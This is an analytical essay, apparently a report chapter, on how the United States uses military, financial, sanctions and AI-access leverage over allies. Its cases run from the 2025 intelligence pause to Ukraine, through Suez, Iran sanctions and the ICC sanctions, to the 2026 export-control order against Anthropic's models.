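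The most serious setback came in Russia's Kursk region, where Ukraine had held territory since August 2024. Russian troops broke through during the pause and retook the main town, Sudzha, by 13 March. Ukrainian officers told reporters that the loss of American intelligence had cost lives. But Russian drone units had been cutting the main supply road for weeks, and the Ukrainian position was already close to collapse, so the pause may have hastened the retreat without causing it. A suspension of several months would have shown much more clearly how dependent Ukraine was on American intelligence, but it would also have been much more dangerous.

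### What the pressure achieved

In the Jeddah statement, quoted in The Independent's *US ends pause on intelligence and security assistance to Ukraine*, Ukraine said it was ready to accept an "immediate, interim 30-day ceasefire" if Russia accepted it too. This was a concession, since Kyiv had offered only a truce in the air and at sea before the talks. Ukraine also gave up its demand that security guarantees come first, and promised to conclude the agreement Trump wanted on its minerals.

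The ceasefire never took effect, because Russia attached conditions and agreed only to a limited pause in attacks on energy facilities. Zelensky therefore lost little by accepting it, and doing so helped him argue that Moscow was the obstacle to peace. The minerals agreement Ukraine signed on 30 April was milder than the American drafts of February and did not treat past military aid as a debt.

Ukraine continued to refuse larger demands. In April Zelensky rejected an American proposal that included recognising Russia's annexation of Crimea. In November 2025 the United States presented a 28-point plan under which Ukraine would give up the part of the Donetsk region it still held, limit its army to 600,000 people and renounce NATO membership. Reuters reported that American officials had again threatened to cut off intelligence and weapons. Ukraine negotiated a higher limit on its army but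 did not agree to hand over the territory.

The threat had worked quickly when Washington asked for a concession Ukraine could tolerate. It was less effective when Washington asked for land, because Ukraine could expect that loss to hurt it even if the intelligence continued. Kyiv could also refuse more easily because European governments were funding much of its budget and Ukrainian factories made most of the drones its soldiers used.

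### Mission data, software and spare parts

The buyer of a modern weapon may need its maker's support for decades. Fighter aircraft recognise hostile radars by comparing signals with a stored library, known as mission data. Opponents change their radars, so specialists must keep updating the library. In 2024 an American air force unit, with Danish and Norwegian help, reprogrammed the jamming equipment on Ukraine's second-hand F-16s. During the March 2025 pause, press reports said Washington had stopped these updates. The aircraft could still fly, but their protection would have worsened as Russian radars changed.

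Washington has also had a say over weapons that European states supplied. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that American approval rules covered Ukraine's use of Britain's Storm Shadow missile, because the missile relied on American targeting data.

France has similar power over its customers. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, writes that France withheld the source code for the radar, mission computer and electronic warfare equipment of the Rafale fighters it sold to India. India needs French permission for any substantial change, including fitting its own weapons. Buying from a middle power can therefore reduce a country's dependence on Washington but leave its air force dependent on the supplier.

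### Does the F-35 have a kill switch?

The cut in aid to Ukraine worried governments that had bought the F-35, an American stealth fighter flown by many European air forces. In March 2025 a spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt told the newspaper *Bild* that reports of a remote "kill switch" were more than a rumour. The American defence department's F-35 programme office answered that no such switch existed. Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. The Swiss defence ministry also denied that anyone could block its jets remotely, but acknowledged that Western fighters depend on American systems for secure communications and satellite navigation.

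Nobody has published evidence of a kill switch in the F-35, but foreign buyers cannot inspect the source code to rule one out. The Pentagon said in 2009 that it would not give the code to any partner, including Britain. Gijs Tuinman, a Dutch defence minister of state, suggested in February 2026 that owners could "jailbreak" the software like an iPhone. Jailbreaking might let them alter a program, but it would not supply engine parts or recordings of new Russian radars.

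Even without a hidden kill switch, the United States could gradually ground a foreign F-35 fleet by withholding mission data and spare parts. Most buyers depend on American laboratories for the data and draw the parts from a shared pool that the American government owns. If deliveries stopped, the jets would keep flying for a time, but mechanics would have to strip some of them to repair others. How long a fleet would last depends on each country's stocks, which governments keep secret. Israel negotiated the right to add its own systems and do more of its own maintenance, so a valued customer can obtain better terms.

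Washington removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, and kept the jets Turkey had ordered. After the pause in aid to Ukraine, Portugal's defence minister questioned whether his country should buy F-35s, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, ordered a review of a planned purchase of 88. But Denmark announced in October 2025 that it would buy 16 more, even though Trump had spoken of taking Greenland, which is Danish territory. No European company sold a comparable stealth fighter, and replacing its fleet would have left Denmark weaker for years.

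### Planet Labs and the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Planet Labs, a Californian company with more than 200 satellites, photographs most of the Earth's land about once a day. *Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes how news organisations used Planet's images to report damage to American bases and a strike on an Iranian school that killed 175 people. On 6 March Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf by four days. On 11 March it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran.

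On 4 April Planet Labs told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of the conflict area, including those taken since about 9 March, because the American government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so. The company would make exceptions for urgent needs and the public interest. Vantor, formerly Maxar, said the government had not contacted it (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Vantor was already applying its own restrictions in parts of the Middle East.

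Planet complied with a voluntary request, so American officials did not need to issue an order. Defence and intelligence work was the fastest-growing part of the company's business, so it had good reason to avoid a dispute. Every American operator of imaging satellites also needs a federal licence, which lets the government block the release of its pictures on national security grounds. According to CJR, the government has never formally used this power, known as "shutter control".

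The company said it wanted to stop adversaries from using its pictures to attack American and allied forces. Sam Lair, a researcher on weapons proliferation, said a two-week delay would have solved that problem. He suspected that the government wanted to avoid embarrassment. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used pictures from any American supplier. Iran had its own sources, and American officials sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying it with imagery.

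The restriction did more to limit what everyone else could see. In May the *Washington Post* identified damage to 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, explains that the newspaper's reporters started from 128 pictures published by Iranian media and checked 109 of them against images from Copernicus, the European Union's Earth-observation programme. The sites were in six Gulf states, whose citizens had to learn about the damage from Iranian and European satellites.

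Planet restored access in early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but the change did not last. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) describes a November *New York Times* report that the restrictions covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. At the end of November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) again attributed Planet's limits to an American request.

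Washington also asked the European Union to delay releasing its own satellite images. Al Arabiya's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images' release* (2026) dates the request to 26 May. On 13 July the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member governments, ordered a 24-hour delay for images of part of the Gulf of Oman. Two weeks later the Council declared the decision void, and the European Commission would not explain why.

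In November the Commission admitted to other restrictions after the investigative group Bellingcat found delays in images of Gaza and the Israeli coast, according to Agence France-Presse's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). The Commission said these restrictions protected European interests, and nothing public shows that Washington had requested them. European governments could have refused the American request of 26 May because they owned the satellites, but they chose to grant it.

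### European replacements by late 2026

Some European governments have reduced their dependence on American imagery since the pause. Poland and the Netherlands ordered radar satellites from Iceye in 2025. At the end of that year, Germany agreed to pay a joint venture of Iceye and the arms company Rheinmetall about €1.7 billion for radar images until 2030. In January 2026, President Emmanuel Macron said that France was providing two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence, which a year earlier had come overwhelmingly from the United States. He did not explain how he had measured this, and France's share might not include the most urgent missile warnings.

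Europe will take longer to develop its own missile warning. France and Germany agreed in October 2025 to develop a joint system of satellites and ground radars, but it was not yet in service in late 2026. The European Union's planned communications network, IRIS², is not due to offer full service until around 2030. Meanwhile, European governments have been buying American weapons for Ukraine, including Patriot interceptors, through a NATO scheme launched in July 2025, but Washington still decides whether to release them.

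The European Union has also tried to limit foreign control over weapons design. Its €150 billion programme of defence loans, adopted in May 2025, generally limits parts from outside the Union and a few partner countries to 35 per cent of a product's cost. For complex systems such as missile defences, the manufacturer must also be able to change the design without a foreign government's permission. This rule addresses the problem India has with its Rafales, though it applies only to purchases made with the loans.

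Other middle powers have found it hard to escape dependence by buying new satellites. The United Arab Emirates now operates five radar satellites, and Kelevitch notes that nobody in Washington can switch them off. But the Emirates built them with Iceye, so the country depends partly on Finnish export policy. Chinese rockets launched all of Pakistan's satellites. Iceye, Europe's main alternative to American imagery, has relied on SpaceX, an American company, to launch most of its satellites.

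## Economic dominance: Suez in 1956 and European trade with Iran in 2018

The United States can also put pressure on its allies through money and trade. In 1956 it made Britain abandon an invasion of Egypt by refusing to help defend the pound. In 2018 it ended most European trade with Iran, although Britain, France and Germany had promised to keep that trade going. The British government gave in publicly in 1956, while in 2018 European banks and companies gave in even though their governments did not.

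### The run on the pound

On 26 July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed that Israel would attack first, giving the other two an excuse to intervene. Israel invaded the Sinai peninsula on 29 October, and Britain and France began their offensive two days later. President Eisenhower had opposed the use of force from the start.

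Britain was vulnerable because it had fixed the pound at $2.80. Whenever people wanted to sell more pounds than others would buy at that price, the Bank of England had to buy the surplus with dollars from its reserves. The Bank tried to keep at least $2 billion in reserve because it assumed that markets would read a lower figure as a sign of devaluation (Boughton, 2001, *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*). The danger came from the many foreigners who held pounds and might all try to sell them at once, not from trade, since Britain was earning more abroad than it spent.

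The pound was in trouble well before the fighting. *Suez and Sterling, 1956* (Klug and Smith) uses daily exchange rates and reserve figures to show that markets had begun to doubt the fixed rate by July. Harold Macmillan, the chancellor of the exchequer, later reported the losses to parliament (Hansard, 1956). Reserves fell by $57 million between July and September, and would have fallen by about $230 million if Britain had not sold the Trinidad Oil Company. They fell by another $84 million in October and $279 million in November, to $1,965 million, just below the Bank of England's minimum.

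### What Washington refused

Macmillan had counted on American help. In September he sounded out the American treasury secretary, George Humphrey, and went home confident, although Humphrey had promised nothing. Macmillan also expected to borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where Britain was the second-largest member, but a big loan depended almost entirely on the support of the largest member, the United States.

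Washington could therefore pressure Britain without attacking the pound, by refusing to help while others sold it. On 2 November the United Nations General Assembly passed an American resolution calling for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of foreign troops. Four days later, with its troops holding only the northern end of the canal, Britain agreed to a ceasefire. Macmillan thought this would be enough to get American support, but Humphrey wanted the troops out of Egypt. Macmillan sent word that a collapse of the pound could bring a triumph for communism. Humphrey answered that the United States would help once Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations".

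An oil shortage made the currency problem worse. Egypt had blocked the canal by sinking ships in it, and saboteurs in Syria had blown up pumping stations on the pipeline from Iraq. Britain had to replace the lost oil with oil from the Americas, which it had to pay for in dollars. American officials had planned emergency shipments to Europe, but Eisenhower held them back until he was confident that Britain and France would leave. The British government rationed petrol and raised the tax on it by a shilling a gallon.

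Macmillan also faced a deadline of 4 December, when he had to publish the November losses. On 3 December Britain announced that it would withdraw. Humphrey, who had opposed a large IMF loan for weeks, began that day by opposing it again. He then abruptly proposed that Britain draw $561 million at once and arrange the right to draw another $739 million, which together made up its full IMF quota. The IMF's rules forbade lending to cover a large and sustained flight of capital, which was roughly what Britain faced, but its board approved the request on 10 December, with only Egypt abstaining. According to Hansard, a minister told parliament the next day that Britain had promised to repay the money it drew within three years. The American treasury also offered to ask Congress to waive some interest on Britain's postwar loan.

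The financial pressure explains the withdrawal better than the ceasefire. On 6 November the British cabinet also faced condemnation at the United Nations and a Soviet letter that hinted at rocket attacks. Egypt and Israel had almost stopped fighting, which removed the official reason for the invasion. Some historians think Macmillan greatly overstated the losses to his colleagues. By early December the Soviet threat had faded and the reserves had fallen below $2 billion. American support arrived on the day Britain agreed to withdraw.

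France took part in the same invasion but was less exposed to currency speculation. Foreigners could not freely exchange francs for dollars, and Boughton describes speculation against the franc as unimportant. France had also arranged an IMF credit in October, before the attack. But a British general commanded the joint force, and the French could not easily continue without Britain. France's campaign failed largely because Britain's currency was vulnerable, and the experience strengthened support in Paris for a French nuclear bomb. But in early 1958, with a war in Algeria draining its reserves, France had to borrow from the IMF, the United States and its European partners.

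Humphrey's leverage depended on an emergency, and he used it to make one demand. Washington did not tell Britain how to tax or spend. Later dependence on American money did not make Britain follow the United States everywhere, either. Harold Wilson became prime minister in 1964 and needed American help to support the pound for much of the next three years, but he refused to send the British troops that President Johnson wanted in Vietnam.

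### How secondary sanctions work

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to it. The Europeans stayed in and said they wanted trade with Iran to continue.

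US primary sanctions bind Americans and anyone whose business passes through the United States, as dollar payments usually do. When a German company pays a Korean one in dollars, their banks normally settle the payment through correspondent accounts at banks in New York. American prosecutors can therefore charge a foreign bank for moving dollars on behalf of a sanctioned country. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to doing so for Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion.

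Secondary sanctions cover business with no American connection. Suppose a French bank lends euros to an Iranian factory. The loan is legal in France and involves no dollars. The US Treasury can still order American banks to close the French bank's correspondent accounts, or put the French bank on a list of people and companies Americans may not deal with. The bank could then no longer handle dollars for its other customers, and most large companies need dollars.

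Even a small risk of losing access to dollars can be enough to stop a bank from lending to Iran. If a bank earned €5 million a year from Iran and stood to lose €5 billion by being cut off from dollars, it should refuse the business if it thought the chance of punishment exceeded one in a thousand. Minimum nuclear deterrence relies on the same comparison of a small gain with a very large loss. Secondary sanctions are more useful for everyday demands, however, because punishing one bank would do the United States little harm.

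### How European companies left Iran

The French oil company Total had agreed to develop part of Iran's largest gas field, a project worth nearly $5 billion. In May 2018 Total said it would withdraw unless the United States exempted it from sanctions. American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing, and Americans owned over 30 per cent of its shares. French and European officials supported its request, but Total received no exemption and withdrew that August. Peugeot suspended its Iranian joint ventures even though it sold no cars in the United States. Airbus had delivered only three of the 100 aircraft Iran had ordered, and could not deliver the rest because they contained American parts that needed export licences.

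European governments could not rely on their own public bank. The European Commission cleared the way for the European Investment Bank, which belongs to the EU's member states, to finance projects in Iran. The bank's president objected that the bank raised money on American markets and that lending to Iran would endanger its other work.

The EU had a law against complying with American sanctions, the blocking statute, which it adopted in 1996 in response to American measures against Cuba, Iran and Libya. In August 2018 it added the restored Iran sanctions. The statute forbids European companies to obey the listed American laws, makes foreign judgments based on them unenforceable in the EU, and lets companies sue for damages. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if disobeying the laws would seriously harm it.

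A company could usually leave Iran and give a commercial reason, or no reason. The EU's highest court considered such a case in 2021, after Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary cancelled the phone contracts of an Iranian bank's branch in Hamburg. About half of the group's revenue came from the United States. The court ruled that a company did not have to explain a cancellation, but if the evidence suggested it was obeying American law, it might have to show that it had other reasons. The court also told judges to weigh the losses a company would face if it defied Washington. National penalties for breaking the statute were small compared with those losses.

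The clearest conflict between European policy and American power involved SWIFT, a Belgium-based cooperative that carries payment messages between banks worldwide. SWIFT had cut off many Iranian banks in 2012, when the EU wanted it to. In November 2018 it again suspended several Iranian banks, although the EU wanted them to stay connected, after the American treasury secretary warned that SWIFT itself could face sanctions. SWIFT called the step regrettable and said it was protecting the stability of the financial system, but did not mention the American sanctions.

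Goods trade between the EU and Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019. Iran had received few of the economic benefits it expected from the nuclear deal, and in 2019 it began to exceed its limits.

### INSTEX and its one transaction

In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany created a company called INSTEX so that Europe and Iran could keep trading without banks sending payments between them. Suppose a German company sold medicine to Iran while a French company bought Iranian pistachios. The French buyer would pay the German seller in euros, the medicine's buyer in Iran would pay the pistachio grower in rials, and both sellers would receive what they were owed. Seven more European governments became shareholders, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*.

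INSTEX completed one transaction, an export of medical goods in early 2020. In January 2023, its board decided to close it. In a statement the UK government published that March, Britain, France and Germany said European exporters had wanted to use it, but Iran had blocked further deals for political reasons. Iran's foreign ministry responded by accusing the Europeans of hiding their failure to become financially independent of the United States, according to Financial Tribune's *Europe's Lack of Will Behind INSTEX Failure*.

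Iran probably did obstruct INSTEX, because it wanted to sell oil, which the company did not handle. But the scheme would have stayed small even with Iran's cooperation. It could balance European exports only against imports from Iran, which had fallen below €1 billion a year. It also concentrated on humanitarian goods, most of which American sanctions already allowed. It therefore hardly tested whether the ten governments behind it, including those of three of Europe's largest economies, could protect a company from American sanctions.

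The same governments had more success in diplomacy. In 2020 Britain, France and Germany rejected an American attempt to restore United Nations sanctions on Iran. They restored those sanctions themselves in 2025, when they had their own complaints about Iran's nuclear programme. American pressure cut off most of their trade with Iran for years, but they still decided their own votes at the Security Council.

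### Weaponized interdependence

In *Weaponized interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) offer a general explanation for this kind of power. They argue that globalisation often concentrated power, although many economists had expected it to spread power widely because everyone would trade with everyone. A new bank gains most by joining the payment network that other banks already use, so the largest network tends to keep growing, and in time a few hubs carry most of the traffic. A government with legal authority over a hub can then use it against others, if it also has the laws and agencies to do so.

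Farrell and Newman describe two ways a government can use a hub. In the "panopticon effect", it collects information from the traffic passing through the hub. In the "chokepoint effect", it cuts others off from the hub. Lawfare gives examples of both from SWIFT, which supplied the United States with intelligence on terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001 and excluded Iranian banks in 2012.

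American officials could demand SWIFT's records because it kept copies of its messages at a centre in Virginia. After newspapers revealed the surveillance programme in 2006, SWIFT moved the storage of messages sent within Europe to Switzerland. The United States then needed European consent to obtain them, and in 2010 it had to accept European conditions after the European Parliament rejected a first agreement. Moving the data gave Europe some control over the surveillance, but it did not protect SWIFT from the American threat to cut it off in 2018, because the banks that own SWIFT still needed dollars.

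The theory explains the Iran case better than Suez. In 1956 Washington had power over Britain because it was the only lender rich enough to end the run on the pound and had the most influence in the IMF, not because it controlled a hub through which Britain's payments had to pass. Market size also mattered in 2018, since Total feared losing American shareholders as well as access to dollars. Middle powers control some hubs, including some in the chip supply chain, but none of them controls anything used as widely as the dollar.

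Secondary sanctions also need few officials. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as using a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Banks do much of the enforcement that turns this advantage into control. They pay their own staff to check customers against American lists, much as Indian princes paid for the troops that stood behind a British Resident. Banks often refuse legal business too, because they do not know exactly what Washington will punish, and Finnish editors censored their own newspapers for a similar reason.

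A common objection is that this power weakens with use, because each use gives other countries a reason to build alternatives. Farrell and Newman also warn against overuse. Russia began building its own payment-messaging system in 2014, and China launched a system for payments in its currency in 2015. China also kept buying most of Iran's exported oil, largely through small refineries and banks. These buyers have little American business to lose, so secondary sanctions have little effect on them.

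Middle powers have found it harder to escape dependence on the dollar. A European bank that joined a Chinese payment system would still need dollars to serve most of its customers, and it would become more dependent on Beijing. In April 2025, seven years after the United States left the Iran deal, the dollar was on one side of about 89 per cent of foreign-exchange trades. Alternatives may eventually weaken American control, but so far they have grown fastest in countries that Washington had already cut off or threatened to cut off.

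### The sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. It has 125 member states, including Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, but not the United States or Israel. In November 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The court claims jurisdiction over crimes committed in a member state's territory, whatever the suspect's nationality. The United States says no court may try its citizens without its consent, as the lawyer Marc Weller explains in *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

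In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on people involved in such cases, beginning with the prosecutor, Karim Khan, a British citizen. Khan's banks closed his accounts, and Newsday reported that Microsoft had cancelled his official email address. Microsoft's president denied that the company had stopped serving the court. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost the use of her credit cards as soon as the United States sanctioned her that August. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told *Le Monde* that the American company Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. Courthouse News reports that banks outside the United States also closed the accounts of sanctioned people.

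These sanctions target individuals much more precisely than the measures against Iran did. None of these judges had broken a law in Canada, France or the Netherlands, and their own governments could not get the judges' banking services restored. In August 2026 the United States also sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026). The pressure did not quickly change the court's decisions. In July 2025, after Washington had sanctioned several judges, the court rejected an Israeli request to withdraw the warrants.

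On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) describes the six-month delay before the full measures apply as an ultimatum. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) warns that European banks, insurers and technology companies could face secondary sanctions for serving the court. Without a bank, the court could not pay its staff or suppliers.

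DW reports that the court replaced Microsoft Office with German open-source software, which supports the argument that sanctions encourage alternatives. But office software is one of the easier American services to replace. A European bank could hold the court's euros, but it would have to give up much of its other business if it lost its correspondent accounts.

Three ICC judges are suing in American courts to overturn the sanctions on them and the order behind those sanctions, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. Human Rights Watch and three other organisations filed a separate case there in August 2026. Britain denied the Nizam of Hyderabad this form of recourse. But judges from the country that imposed the sanctions will decide these cases under that country's law.

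The EU could add the American order to its blocking statute. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the Commission to do so promptly, but in November the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the statute a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). On 4 December the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, again declined to say whether the EU would use it. Anadolu Agency's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor* reports that one of the American licences still permitting business with the court expires on 7 April 2027. In 2018 the Commission took two months to bring a change to the statute into force, because the European Parliament and the member states had time to object. On the same timetable, it would have to act by early February to finish before the licence expires. The court's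 banks would then have to choose, as SWIFT did in 2018, between breaking a European law that forbids them to obey Washington and risking their access to dollars.

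## Access to AI as a lever: the American restrictions of 2026

Most people who use a frontier AI model have no copy of it and reach it over the internet in data centres, so a government with authority over the model's maker can end their access within hours. In June 2026 the United States barred all foreigners from using the best models of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. In September it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British government testers. It reversed both decisions within weeks.

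### Mythos reaches allied countries

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company kept it off general sale because attackers could use the same skill to break into computers. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these organisations soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

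Allied governments wanted the model too. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that European Union institutions openly demanded access and that only a few countries, including Britain, could run evaluations at first. The British government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, often before their release.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of discussions that included the American government. Most of these organisations provided critical infrastructure, such as power, water, health care and communications. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names 14 of the countries, citing the *Financial Times*. The list includes Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan (every G7 member except Britain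 and the United States), as well as South Korea, India and Australia, but not Brazil. Anthropic granted access to individual organisations that met its security requirements, so their governments gained no right to the model.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic then released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, for a smaller group of approved users, was the same model with some safeguards removed. On 2 June Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release, so Fable 5 had been available for at most ten days when the government intervened.

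On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees. The order made no exception for allies, so it treated a Canadian power company and a French engineer working for Anthropic in California the same as a Russian spy.

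Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Checking account holders' nationality would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that many companies had connected Claude to internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents. An American company could break the rules if such a tool passed a foreign employee's request to Fable 5.

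The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. It had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a separate regulation covering items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

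It was doubtful that either ground covered this case. An analysis in the Harvard Law Review observed that when a foreigner queries a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not reach that far. The letter also covered foreigners of every nationality, while the regulation on military intelligence concerned particular countries. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) still found the government's legal case plausible on its face, though it was unclear whether the law could justify a ban on all foreign use.

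Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, filed the first lawsuit on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded every legal power the government could cite (War on the Rocks). The government lifted the order a week later.

Washington had earlier planned a more orderly system. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, the numbers needed to run a copy. It also placed 18 close allies in a preferred group and limited how much computing power most other countries could import. The Trump administration abandoned the plan that May, before its main rules took effect. Some allies had objected to being outside the preferred group, but governments could at least see from the plan how they would be treated, whereas in June 2026 they had no published criteria to consult.

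### The return of Mythos and Fable

On 26 June a second letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could also use the model. A Japanese engineer at an approved American company could therefore use it again before the Japanese government could.

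The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) sets out the terms in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to report malicious activity to the American government, and to work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also said it would give federal agencies early access to its frontier models so the agencies could test them for weaknesses.

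No foreign government had to concede anything to get Fable 5 back. None took part in the agreement either, although it set the conditions on which their citizens could use the model and left the US government free to withdraw it again.

### What users lost

Tasks stopped halfway at businesses that had built Fable 5 into their daily work. Customers who reached it through large cloud platforms lost it at the same moment, because the order bound Anthropic regardless of which company delivered the service. Most had no contractual remedy. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that companies' continuity plans covered the failure of a supplier, but not a legal requirement that the supplier withdraw a working service.

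Users still had substitutes, including Anthropic's other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, its strongest general model before Fable. Anthropic argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws that had alarmed the government. The order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so foreign organisations in Project Glasswing presumably kept access to the older Mythos Preview. Users could also turn to open-weight models, which the AI Security Institute found to be four to seven months behind closed ones on cybersecurity tasks.

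Switching still took work, since a bank or hospital might have to test the replacement and check its contracts and data rules before sending it confidential material. But few organisations could have come to depend on Fable 5 in ten days. The disruption was much milder than what Ukraine faced when it lost American intelligence in 2025, and it is weak evidence of what would happen if a government lost a model that had run its tax office or air defences for five years.

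### The limits on GPT-5.6

The White House also asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that OpenAI and the administration both regarded the model as "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI agreed to the request, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI said it expected to release the model widely within weeks.

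No law obliged OpenAI to accept the White House's request. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary process in which companies would show advanced models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order ruled out turning this into a licensing system. Officials had not yet set up the process when they approached OpenAI (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). The Commerce Department had issued the earlier ban on Anthropic, and AI companies were unsure whether it or the White House was in charge.

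OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate because it had just seen a competitor, Anthropic, lose its two best products. But Axios' source said OpenAI had started working with the administration on the release before the order to Anthropic, so fear of a similar order cannot be the whole explanation.

Foreign customers had less to complain about with GPT-5.6 than with Fable 5, because nobody outside the approved group had been using GPT-5.6 and so nobody's software stopped working. A government that restricts a model before release can keep foreigners months behind without the disruption that made the June order conspicuous.

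### What the allies asked for and received

The order to Anthropic alarmed European politicians. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, and some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". They concluded that the European Union needed AI of its own.

In the short term, most allied governments wanted more access to American models. Ahead of the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, the Estonian cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that the alliance had to adapt because AI was changing the threats it faced. Stanciuc expected the official programme to barely mention who controlled the models. By then the allies had regained access to Fable 5, but the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5, the version better suited to security work, had all been American.

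Later in July CNBC reported that the government had begun to decide which organisations could use the most powerful models early. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen these organisations themselves, through Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme called Daybreak. The government now had to approve both companies' lists. An administration official, however, said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*.

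CNBC relied on two anonymous sources, but Anthropic's behaviour in September fits their account better than the official's. When the company released Mythos 5.1, it offered the model only to a set of American organisations and said it was coordinating with the government to add domestic and international partners. A company with complete control over its customer list would not have needed to coordinate with the government.

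In August officials told AI companies that the government planned to review only closed models, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. This limited the government's control, because foreign users could still download open-weight models without appearing on an approved list.

### Britain's testers lose access

Britain had better access than most allies. Leading AI companies let the AI Security Institute test their models before release, and the institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. But the companies did this voluntarily. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make them share a model.

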